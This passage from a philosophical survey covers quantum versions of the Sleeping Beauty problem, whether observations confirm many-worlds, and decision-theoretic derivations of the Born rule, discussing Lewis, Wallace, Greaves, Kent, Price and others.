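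Papineau and Durà-Vilà considered one way to strengthen Lewis's case. The physicist Lev Vaidman, an Everettian and a thirder, connects an observer's probabilities before a measurement with the ignorance of her successors, who don't yet know which branch they are in. Beauty's later selves are ignorant in a similar way, so this approach might also imply that on Sunday she should give each waking a probability of 1/2. Papineau and Durà-Vilà thought that if it did, the problem would be with Vaidman's approach, not with the many-worlds interpretation.

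Lewis defended his argument in *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà* (2008). He declined Vaidman's help and questioned how different the two cases are. The basic physics describes a single evolving state, and separate branches emerge only on a large scale, so in both cases one could say that an agent is lost within a single world. He added that even if the cases differ physically, he had constructed them to be the same from the agent's point of view.

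In *Reply to Lewis*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà rejected the assumption that only the agent's point of view matters. They argued that credences should normally match known objective probabilities, which depend on how the world is. For an Everettian, objective probabilities are the weights of branches. The measurement produces two branches, each with a weight of 1/2, but the memory drug produces no branches, so the objective probability of each waking is 1.

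The disagreement is therefore about whether credences should depend on the physical structure of the agent's situation or only on how things look from inside it. Lewis had anticipated the point about weights. He agreed that Beauty's days have nothing like them, but thought this irrelevant to whether someone can assign any probabilities before she divides. That is a fair reply to an Everettian who bases those probabilities on the observer's uncertainty about her future, since Beauty's future selves are related to her in the same way, but it has less force against someone who thinks the weights are the probabilities.

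Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, sided with Lewis on this point. He argued that Papineau and Durà-Vilà had confused the claim that someone wakes on Monday with the claim that it is now Monday. Somebody is also certain to see "up", so certainty that an event will occur does not distinguish days from branches. Wilson thought the real difference between the cases was the role of chance.

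### Adding up the weights

The physicist Sean Carroll describes in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* how he and Charles Sebens reached 1/3. They rely on a separability principle. Roughly, this holds that someone who is unsure which of several identical observers she is should not let her credences depend on what is happening elsewhere in the universe. They use it to derive the Born rule, and then extend the same reasoning to cases where one branch contains several observers. If observer $i$ is in a branch of weight $w_i$, the credence in being that observer is

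$$Cr(i)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Each of Beauty's three wakings is in a branch of weight 1/2. These weights add up to 3/2, so each waking gets a credence of 1/3. This is the thirding formula with branch weights in place of prior probabilities. The credences depend on the weights as well as the number of wakings. If the Heads branch had a weight of 0.9, Beauty's credence in Heads would be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 82%.

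Sebens and Carroll agree with Lewis about the version with a second coin if the second toss is a real quantum measurement. The measurement divides the Tails branch into two branches of weight 1/4, with one waking in each, so Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2. Widstam (2020) explains in *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty* that several physicists reject Lewis's comparison because a measurement divides an observer's weight between her successors, but the passage from Monday to Tuesday does not.

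Vaidman calls the weight of a branch its "measure of existence". His *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014) describes 1/3 as the simple result of replacing Beauty's coin with a quantum one, and Lewis's answer as an error. He had already defended 1/3 in *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*, which also gives an argument that needs no quantum coin. In that argument, Beauty sleeps for a century, goes through the experiment every week, and wakes about 7,827 times. Vaidman thinks her credence in Heads should then be 1/3, and should be the same if the researchers run the experiment only once.

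A halfer can accept the first claim and reject the second. Widstam points out that in a long series of tosses, halfing also gives a credence close to 1/3, because in almost every likely sequence about a third of the wakings follow Heads. The halfer's answer depends on the number of tosses. With two tosses, the share of wakings that follow Heads is 1 if both land Heads, 1/3 if they differ and 0 if both land Tails. The halfer's credence is the average of these shares weighted by probability, which is 5/12.

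Zhang objects to a quantum derivation of 1/3 by Na'ama Hallakoun, Berry Groisman and Vaidman. They write down the state of the world for each day. On Monday, Beauty is awake in both branches, and on Tuesday she is awake after Tails and asleep after Heads. All four combinations of day and branch have the same amplitude. When she wakes, she can rule out Tuesday after Heads, so they give 1/3 to each of the other three.

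In Zhang's view, this rescales the probabilities twice. The amplitudes already give each branch a probability of 1/2, and these are probabilities of whole worlds, not of events within them. Since there is only one split, Beauty should assign 1/2 to the Heads world and divide the other half between Monday and Tuesday. Zhang then argues that the same answer holds for an ordinary coin, and that thirders repeat a mistake d'Alembert made in the eighteenth century about the chance of getting at least one Heads in two tosses. D'Alembert stopped tossing if the first coin landed Heads, listed three cases (Heads, Tails then Heads, and Tails then Tails), and treated them as equally likely, which gave him 2/3 instead of the correct 3/4.

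But Beauty's two wakings after Tails both happen, whereas a second toss decides which of d'Alembert's last two cases happens. A thirder can therefore deny that the wakings have to share the probability of a single case. Rescaling the weights on waking isn't clearly a mistake either. The Born rule gives an observer's credence in each branch when every branch contains one successor, but it doesn't settle what she should believe when one branch contains two of her wakings. Sebens and Carroll count the branch's full weight at each waking, whereas Zhang divides it between the two wakings. This is the original disagreement between thirders and halfers, which the quantum coin hasn't removed.

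### Would any observation support many worlds?

Thirding seems to favour theories with more observers, and many worlds has a great many. Suppose an observer, whom Wilson calls Wombat, thinks it equally likely that many worlds is true and that each measurement has a single random result. He measures a spin and sees "up". On many worlds, somebody was certain to see "up", whereas on the one-world theory the probability was only 1/2. If his evidence is just that somebody saw "up", his credence in many worlds should rise to

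$$\frac{\frac12\times1}{\frac12\times1+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac23$$

His credence in many worlds would have risen by the same amount if he had seen "down". Each further measurement doubles the odds, so after ten he would favour many worlds by 1,024 to one. Darren Bradley observed that people in antiquity could have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds just by thinking of the theory and then looking at the weather. Starting with a low credence does little to prevent this, because branching happens all the time. Wilson estimates that the starting credence would have to be well below one in $10^{20}$.

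Bradley (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, blocks this conclusion by describing the evidence more fully. We have to take into account how we obtained an observation. In Arthur Eddington's example, a net with a wide mesh catches only large fish, so a catch of large fish is poor evidence that a lake has no small ones. Bradley describes Wombat's evidence as roughly "I learned by a random procedure that 'up' occurs in this branch". On many worlds, Wombat might equally well have been the successor who saw "down", so the probability of this evidence is 1/2 on both theories and his credence doesn't change.

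Wilson accepts this result but finds a gap in the argument. Bradley inferred that because Wombat was not certain to see both results, he was equally likely to see either. That doesn't follow, because the selection might have favoured "up" 99% of the time. Elga's rule of equal credence for indistinguishable observers would fill the gap, but it would also apply to branches with different weights, where it contradicts the Born rule. Wilson instead argues from symmetry that if the two branches have equal weights, nothing favours one result over the other.

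Bradley applied the same analysis to Technicolor Beauty, in which Beauty sees red paper on one day and blue on the other. The probability that today's paper is red is 1/2 after either Heads or Tails, so seeing red shouldn't raise her credence in Tails. Wilson agrees, but says this refutes only thirders whose credence in Heads starts at 1/2 and moves to 1/3 when they see the paper, because a sensible thirder is at 1/3 as soon as she wakes.

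The worry about many worlds can therefore arise again before Wombat looks at the result. He could be the only observer in the one-world theory or either of the two observers in many worlds. If he weights each theory by its number of observers, as a thirder does in Sleeping Beauty, his credence in many worlds is already 2/3. Bradley argues that thirders must accept this or explain how Wombat's case differs from Beauty's.

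### Whether it matters that the coin is a chance event

Wilson answers that a chance event decides how often Beauty wakes, but no chance event decides whether many worlds is true. On Sunday, Beauty knows the coin's chance and has no special evidence about how it lands, so her credence in Heads should be 1/2. When she wakes, it may be Tuesday, in which case being awake now is evidence of Tails. Because she can no longer rule out having such evidence, she needn't keep her credence at 1/2, and Elga's argument makes it 1/3. Wombat, however, never matched his credence in many worlds to a known chance.

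Wilson tests this explanation by imagining different physics, in which God tosses a coin at every measurement to decide whether to create a second branch with the other result. Someone who is certain of this story should reason like Beauty and think two branches more likely than one. Wilson does not consider this a problem, because the measurement still gives that person no reason to believe the story itself.

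Bradley replies that chance explains only why the starting credence is 1/2. Halfers and thirders disagree about whether waking should change that credence, and where it came from seems irrelevant to their dispute. In his example, Beauty thinks the number of stars visible on Monday night is equally likely to be odd or even. The researchers wake her once if it is odd and twice if it is even. Under Wilson's distinction, she should be a thirder about the coin and a halfer about the stars. If she updates as a Lewisian halfer does, learning that it is Monday raises her credence in an odd number to 2/3. Wilson had called it crazy to be 2/3 confident that a future fair coin will land Heads, and Bradley thinks it no better to treat the day of the week as evidence about the stars.

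Bradley also imagines that God tossed a single coin to choose between many worlds and the one-world theory. Wilson's argument then seems to apply to Wombat, so Wombat's credence in many worlds would rise after a measurement. It wouldn't rise if God had chosen without tossing a coin. Bradley finds this difference inexplicable.

Bradley accepts the result that Wilson calls crazy. He compares Beauty with someone who has an imperfect crystal ball, which shows a picture of Heads if a coin will land Heads and nothing if it will land Tails. A blank ball is evidence for Tails, even though it may look broken. He argues that hearing "Monday" and not "Tuesday" is likewise evidence for Heads. The comparison is inexact because the ball is blank only if the coin will land Tails, whereas Beauty hears "today is Monday" at one of her wakings whichever way the coin lands.

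A thirder can also answer Bradley without relying on chance, if she counts observers by weight. On the one-world theory, Wombat has one successor with weight 1. On the many-worlds theory, he has two, each with weight 1/2. The totals are equal, so his credence in many worlds stays at 1/2. Beauty's credence in Heads is still 1/3, because her two wakings after Tails each have the full weight of their branch. This answer uses the physical difference between days and branches that Papineau and Durà-Vilà pointed out.

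Weighting observers by branch requires comparing weights across theories, and it is not obvious why someone in a branch of weight 1/2 should count as half an observer. *Quantum Theory and Determinism* concedes that people can't feel their branch's weight or measure it by any experiment within the branch. Weighting also doesn't help with Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, who favours a larger universe over a smaller one, because the larger universe's additional observers needn't have reduced weights.

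### Thirding among branches, halfing among theories

Widstam, in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tries to explain why Beauty should treat the coin and the stars differently. Like Wilson, he makes her a thirder about the quantum coin and a halfer about the stars, but his reason is that both results of a quantum coin exist. He assumes that many worlds is true and that Beauty should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist. With a quantum coin, all three of her wakings exist and have equal weight, so she gives each 1/3. With the stars, only one of the two possibilities exists, so she keeps 1/2 for each and splits the 1/2 for an even number between Monday and Tuesday.

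Widstam applies the same distinction to the Presumptuous Philosopher, who would be right to expect to be in a branch with many observers but wrong to favour a theory because it contains more of them, since only one of the rival theories is true. For the same reason, a measurement doesn't count as evidence for many worlds. Widstam accepts that learning it is Monday should change Beauty's credence about the stars. There is no objective chance for her new credence to contradict, and the day is relevant to how many times she wakes.

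The table gives the credence that each view assigns to the three wakings.

| View | Monday, Heads | Monday, Tails | Tuesday, Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch weights before any rescaling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Peter Lewis, if many worlds is true | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Papineau and Durà-Vilà, for an Everettian thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sebens and Carroll, original case | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sebens and Carroll, if a second measurement chooses the day | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
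| Bradley, with or without chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Wilson, if a chance event decides | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Widstam, if both results exist | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Widstam, if only one exists | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Zhang, with either coin | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Widstam's account gives a reason for the distinction that Bradley found inexplicable, but it makes Beauty's credence depend on physics that she may know little about. If the way someone flips an ordinary coin already determines how it lands, then only one result exists and she should be a halfer about it. If quantum events affect the flip enough to produce both results, she should be a thirder. She may also be unsure whether many worlds is true. If she gives it a credence of 1/2 and the researchers use a quantum coin, her credence in Heads on waking should be

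$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac13+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac5{12}$$

and it should change whenever she reads a good argument about the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

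## Betting on a measurement when every outcome happens

An Everettian who knows the weights of two branches still has to decide what a bet on one of them is worth. Suppose a physicist is about to measure a particle's spin. The "up" branch will have a weight of 2/3 and the "down" branch 1/3, and she can buy a ticket that pays $30 in the "up" branch. She is certain that both results will occur. If she buys it, her successor in the "up" branch will collect $30, and her successor in the "down" branch will have lost the price of the ticket.

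By the Born rule, the ticket is worth $20. If she counted the two branches equally, she would pay up to $15. She would pay nothing if she cared only about the worse-off successor, and almost $30 if she cared only about the better-off one. The last two policies would look absurd with an ordinary coin, because only one result would happen, but what is wrong with them is harder to say when both successors exist.

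### An argument from symmetry

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent must bet by the Born rule. Wallace, in *Everettian Rationality*, defended Deutsch's proof as essentially successful if one assumes many worlds. He later gave a more rigorous version in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace 2009). Some of its axioms are about what the agent can do. She can arrange measurements with any weights, award any prize in any branch, and erase the record of a result. The others are about what she prefers:

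- Her preferences put the available acts in a consistent order.
- If each of her successors would prefer one continuation to another, so does she. Wallace calls this diachronic consistency.
- She doesn't care about branching in itself, as long as it leaves everyone's prize the same (branching indifference).
- Her preferences depend only on the physical state in which an act leaves her branch (state supervenience).
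- She ignores microscopic differences, and a small enough change to two acts doesn't reverse her preference between them.

Suppose first that the weights are equal, and compare a ticket that pays on "up" with one that pays on "down". They lead to the states

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,|\text{up, prize}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,|\text{down, nothing}\rangle$$

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,|\text{up, nothing}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,|\text{down, prize}\rangle$$

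Suppose each successor then erases the record of the spin and keeps only her prize, if she has one. Both tickets now lead to the same state, with half the weight on "prize" and half on "nothing", so by state supervenience the physicist is indifferent between them. The successors don't care whether they erase the record, so by diachronic consistency the physicist doesn't care either. She must therefore have been indifferent between the original tickets.

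For unequal weights, suppose the "up" successor makes a second measurement with two equally weighted results and keeps her prize whatever she sees. The state changes from

$$\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,|\text{up, prize}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|\text{down, nothing}\rangle$$

to

$$\sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|\text{up}_1,\text{prize}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|\text{up}_2,\text{prize}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|\text{down, nothing}\rangle$$

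The three branches now have equal weights, and the ticket pays in two of them. By branching indifference, the second measurement does not change the ticket's value. The physicist should therefore value her ticket as she would a prize in any two of three equally weighted branches.

Three tickets, one for each of the equal branches, would guarantee her $30. If their values add up, each is worth $10, and the original ticket, which is equivalent to two of them, is worth $20. Wallace reaches this result by defining the utility of a middling prize as the weight at which she would exchange it for a bet on the best prize. He uses diachronic consistency again to let her successors make such exchanges. The proof doesn't determine how much she likes money, so she may pay less than $20 if a second $15 matters less to her than the first.

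Wallace thinks this gives the many-worlds view an advantage over the usual view of chance, where most theorists simply postulate that a person's credence should match a chance she knows.

### Why not count branches?

Wallace argues against counting the "up" and "down" successors equally because quantum mechanics does not define a number of branches to count. Equal counting may seem fairer because the successors are equally real and neither can feel her branch's weight. But branches emerge from the quantum state only on a large scale, and their number depends on how finely one describes that state. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) gives the example of a description with 100 branches that a finer one divides into 10,000. He adds that there is no reason to expect even the ratio of "up" to "down" branches to stay roughly the same when the description changes.

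Counting branches would cause problems even if the number of branches were definite. Before the second measurement, one of two branches contains the prize, so an agent who counts branches values the ticket at $15. Afterwards, two of three do, and she values it at $20. If the winner measured enough particles, the ticket would be worth nearly $30, much as Yudkowsky's lottery player hoped to win by copying herself after the draw. The winner doesn't care whether she makes these measurements, but her earlier self would pay to ensure she did.

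Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, objects that a rule isn't rational just because it is the only one available. He imagines people in a simulation whose world divides whenever they press a button. They would like to count all their successors equally, but they can't find out how many there will be. They know only that the simulators write a number in each new world, and that the numbers for a given outcome always add up to the same total. Weighting outcomes by these totals is consistent, and it is the only method they have that doesn't depend on how many worlds contain each outcome. But the numbers are only decoration, and a world with a larger number is no more important than any other.

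Kent's example shows that consistency isn't enough. But his simulated people are missing a fact about how many successors they have, whereas on Wallace's view there is no such fact about branches. The symmetry argument also fails in the simulation, because two outcomes with equal totals can have different numbers of successors and so lead to physically different results.

Kent suggests that an agent might count distinct states of mind instead of branches. This would avoid the first problem if states of mind had sharper boundaries than branches, but not the second, since the winner could still multiply her states of mind by looking at more results.

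Copying machines make a definite number of people, and only when someone switches them on, whereas quantum branching is constant and has no definite number of branches. Wallace accepts that someone could make a copy of himself, send the copy to do a dangerous job and take steps to stop the copy shirking it. He considers this arguably callous but not irrational, because such conflicts would be rare. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse, Wallace (2005) compared several imaginary worlds and concluded that a probability rule can be derived only where the branching is imprecise, as in quantum mechanics. The argument for the Born rule therefore doesn't show how to weight copies.

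### Caring about every successor

The physicist's weights need a meaning as well as a derivation, because she isn't ignorant of anything that will happen. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, interprets them as degrees of care. The physicist should care about all her successors for the same reason that anyone else cares about her one future self, and the weights measure how much she cares about each. If the ticket costs $c$, then buying it gives $30-c$ to a successor she cares about twice as much as the one who loses $c$:

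$$\tfrac23(30-c)-\tfrac13c=20-c$$

She buys it if it costs less than $20, without being uncertain about anything.

On the self-locating reading, as in Vaidman's approach, the 2/3 is each successor's credence in "up" before she looks at the dial. The physicist can foresee that both successors will value the ticket at $20 at that point, so she has some reason to value it at $20 now.

The readings differ if the physicist is betting for someone else. Suppose she will die before the measurement and wants the money for her daughter. She will have no successors who could be ignorant of the result, so her valuation can't come from theirs, although it might come from her daughter's. On Greaves's reading, she can care about the daughter in each branch. Greaves also rejects a third view, which Wallace once held, that the physicist should feel uncertain before the measurement about which result she will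 see.

Deutsch's proof assumes that an agent doesn't care how a machine measures the spin if the particle and the prizes are the same. This assumption is harder to defend if we give up uncertainty. It is natural for someone who only wants to know which result she will get, but someone who cares about whole branches might care about other differences between them. Greaves therefore recommended accepting the Born rule as a more basic principle of rational action and using the proof to show that it is coherent. In the 2009 version, Wallace derives the assumption from his other axioms, so the disagreement is now about those axioms.

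Kent thinks caring can't explain why the results physicists observe fit the Born rule. In another of his simulated worlds, each press of the button creates one world with outcome 0 and one with outcome 1, but people have feelings three times as intense after a 0. It would make sense to care three times as much about the people who see a 0, and so to give 0 a weight of 3/4. After many presses, though, most people will have seen 0 about half the time. An Everettian can reply that Kent is counting people again, and that quantum branches can't be counted. But she still needs a reason to expect to be among the people whose results fit the weights, and how much she cares about them doesn't give her one.

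### Fairness among successors

The philosopher Huw Price accepts that a person may care about all her successors, but doesn't see why she should then maximise a weighted average. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Price 2008), a swimmer loses his right leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy, and he accepts the small risk that the operation will go badly. He becomes much less willing when he learns that they will copy his whole body, take the leg from the copy and leave the copy to wake without it. Price doubts that the swimmer should feel better on learning that the copy will wake in another branch with a very low weight.

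We ordinarily disregard an unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist. If the many-worlds view is right, he does exist, and Price sees no reason for his pain to matter less because his branch has a low weight. Choosing a bet is then like dividing goods among a group. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it unfair and prefer the first. Price thinks an Everettian might likewise refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum just to give others a modest benefit. She might also buy lottery tickets that cost most of her successors a little but guarantee that one of them wins.

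Greaves answered at a conference in 2007 that the parent's children are different people, whereas the Everettian's successors are all her. Price replied that theories of choice don't depend on who receives the benefits. A parent who expected to be reincarnated as one of the children could still want to treat all seven fairly.

Kent adds several policies of this kind. One agent ranks bets by how well her worst-off successor does, another by her best-off successor, and a third by the successor in the middle of the distribution. The third would pay up to $30 for the physicist's ticket, since more than half the weight is on winning. Each policy violates some axiom of the sort Wallace uses, but Kent thinks it dogmatic to call the policies irrational when each has a clear motive. If there are many worlds, someone who wants her best possible future self to exist has a reason to rank bets by her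 best-off successor. She would lack that reason in a single world, where that self might never exist.

Wallace replies to Price that an agent can express much of this concern in her utilities. If she thinks it terrible for any successor to lose a leg, she can give that outcome a very low utility and refuse most bets that risk it. If she refuses such bets no matter how little weight the branches with that outcome have, she violates Wallace's continuity axiom. He considers this a minor problem because the axiom mainly excludes infinite utilities, which cause the same difficulties in ordinary decision theory.

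Lowering the utility of losing a leg works well for an agent whose only concern is that certain outcomes are very bad. But it makes every gamble that risks a leg worse, including an ordinary gamble that leaves all her successors in the same condition, so it doesn't capture a preference about how good and bad outcomes are spread among them.

### Hedging, and changing one's mind

Such a preference could affect real decisions. Suppose a woman can pay for only one of two vaccines. Exactly one of them works, and it is the same one in every branch, because the branches share the relevant biology. She thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccine A works. If she funds A in every branch, there is a 60% chance that everyone gets a working vaccine and a 40% chance that nobody does. She could instead measure a spin whose two outcomes have equal weight, and fund A on "up" and B on "down". Branches with half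 of the total weight are then certain to get a working vaccine.

If she values a result in proportion to the weight of the branches that have the vaccine, she prefers to fund A everywhere, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. But suppose she cares more about going from no success to some than from some to complete success, and values a successful share $w$ at $\sqrt w$. Then funding A everywhere is worth 0.6, and hedging is worth $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71.

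She can accept most of the symmetry argument. She treats equal weights alike and doesn't care about needless branching. She also agrees that a prize in a branch of weight 2/3 is as good as a prize in two branches of weight 1/3. She rejects only the last step, in which the values of separate branches add up.

Wallace's defence of that step depends on what the woman's successors will want. He answers a similar case from Adam Elga, in which a student prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in some branches and history in others. Wallace asks what will stop the student who gets history from changing her mind, since switching to physics doesn't hurt her counterpart in the other branch. Likewise, the woman's "down" successor still thinks A is more likely to work, so if she cares only about her own branch, she will fund A after all. The hedge then fails unless her earlier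 self finds a way to force her to fund B.

Wallace grants that people sometimes bind themselves, as when someone asks a friend not to let him order a third glass of wine. But he thinks such conflicts make sense only if a person and her future selves generally agree. An Everettian branches constantly, so if branching regularly put her in conflict with her successors, she could never carry out a plan.

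However, the "down" successor might still care about the other branch. She would then fund B willingly, for the same reason that her earlier self chose the hedge, so the two would not conflict. An updateless agent would do the same. Wallace's axioms exclude this successor because they make her preferences depend only on the state of her own branch. Price objects that this rules out such people by fiat, and he is right about this version of the hedger. Consistency over time means that she can't care about the spread before the measurement and only about her own branch afterwards, but it doesn't determine which attitude she should give up.

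Wallace could also answer by describing the outcomes more fully. Perhaps the student values history more if the process that led her to it also made her a physicist in another branch. Her preferences would then be consistent, but Wallace acknowledges that decision theory couldn't work if the value of every outcome depended on how it came about. The axioms also constrain preferences less as he allows more such descriptions.

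His strongest practical point is that no one could keep track of everything that happens in other branches. The hedger doesn't need to, because she is concerned with one decision and knows what her counterpart is doing, but she couldn't extend her policy to every event in her life.

A related dispute concerns branches in which the agent has no successor. Suppose somebody cares only about her own experiences and considers a bet that would kill her instantly in every branch where she loses. Some have argued that she should accept, since every successor she has will win. Wallace is sceptical, and notes that the argument requires her to care nothing for other people. The argument also leaves out the futures she would lose by dying, which is hard to reconcile with Greaves's view that she should care about every branch in proportion to its weight.

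### Imprecise weights

The imprecision that Wallace uses against counting also affects the weights. If it is partly arbitrary where one branch ends and another begins, the total weight of the "up" branches is only approximate. Kent infers that some pairs of acts have no definite order, and that nobody could therefore satisfy Wallace's first axiom. The imprecision hardly matters for the physicist, since a tiny error in the weight changes the value of her ticket by a tiny amount, but it may matter when the stakes are extreme. A branch with weight $10^{-25}$ and utility $-10^{30}$ lowers the average by 100,000, so she would have to examine the most improbable branches before making an ordinary decision. Expected utility theory has the same problem with tiny chances in a single world.

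A more serious objection is that the argument is circular. Branches exist because of decoherence, in which parts of the quantum state stop interfering with one another. Decoherence is never perfect, and physicists judge it good enough when the remaining exceptions have very small weight. Kent, following the physicist Wojciech Zurek, objects that this standard already treats small weight as small probability. If so, the argument would show only that agents who exist in branches defined by the Born rule should also bet by it.

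*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) reworks the formal proof and corrects some problems in it. The sequel, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics II* (2018), examines the axioms, repeats the worry about circularity and denies that the result makes it rational for Everettians to use the Born rule. Kent himself proposes that a one-world theory could do without probability and predict only that no one will find a much simpler description of the observed results. In *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011) argue that this proposal has conceptual problems and that one-world theories share some of the difficulties he finds in many worlds.

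Wallace restated the case for many worlds in August 2026. Physicists now apply quantum mechanics to large systems as well as small ones, and he argues that no existing alternative reproduces all of its successful predictions. Taken literally, the theory describes a branching world. Wallace thinks it is odd to reject many worlds on philosophical grounds, since philosophers usually let physics constrain their views. He lists Price among those whose objections about probability are used to reject it.

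But Price's argument doesn't assume that the many-worlds theory is false, since it is about what a believer in that theory may reasonably want. Wallace is more cautious on that question in the 2026 paper than in his proof. In 2009, he claimed that a rational Everettian must act as if the Born rule were true. He now says that branch weights offer "the possibility of deriving" the link between chance and credence from weaker assumptions than a one-world theory needs.

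### When the two coins call for the same choice

The hedger's case shows what it would take for a quantum coin and an ordinary pre-split coin to be interchangeable. Let $V(w)$ be the value a woman places on succeeding in branches with a total weight of $w$ and failing in the rest, with $V(0)=0$ and $V(1)=1$. An ordinary coin with a chance $p$ of success leaves her succeeding in every branch or in none. If she maximises expected utility when she is uncertain, its value to her is the first expression below. A quantum coin with weight $p$ on success has the second value:

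$$p\,V(1)+(1-p)\,V(0)=p\qquad\qquad V(p)$$

She should treat the two coins alike in every bet of this kind if and only if $V(p)=p$ for every $p$. With more than two prizes, the value of any mixture of branches must be the weighted average of the values its outcomes would have if each happened in every branch. The same kind of condition applied to copies, where the arrangements for awarding prizes were equally good only if a second winner added as much as the first.

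| What she wants | Value of success in half the weight | Coin she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| The highest weighted average | 0.5 | Neither |
| Success spread widely, valued at $\sqrt w$ | 0.71 | Quantum |
| At least some successor to succeed | 1 | Quantum |
| No successor to fail | 0 | Ordinary |

A woman who hates inequality between her successors also prefers the ordinary coin, because they all get the same result. One who wants variety, like Elga's student, prefers the quantum coin.

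The two absolute policies in the table give an Everettian little reason to prefer one act to another. Price observes that whenever she decides to do something, some of her successors will fail to do it. Almost anything she tries will also succeed in some branch of tiny weight. Nearly every act therefore satisfies her if she wants only that some successor succeeds, and almost none does if she can't accept any failure. To have a reason to choose between acts, she has to say how much weight is enough, and she can then no longer treat weight as irrelevant.

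The comparison also assumes that the weights match the chances and that she places the same bets in corresponding branches.

An Everettian may also find it hard to arrange a coin toss that has the same result for all her successors, since quantum events may affect how a penny lands. To be sure of a shared result, she would have to bet on something like an unknown digit of pi.
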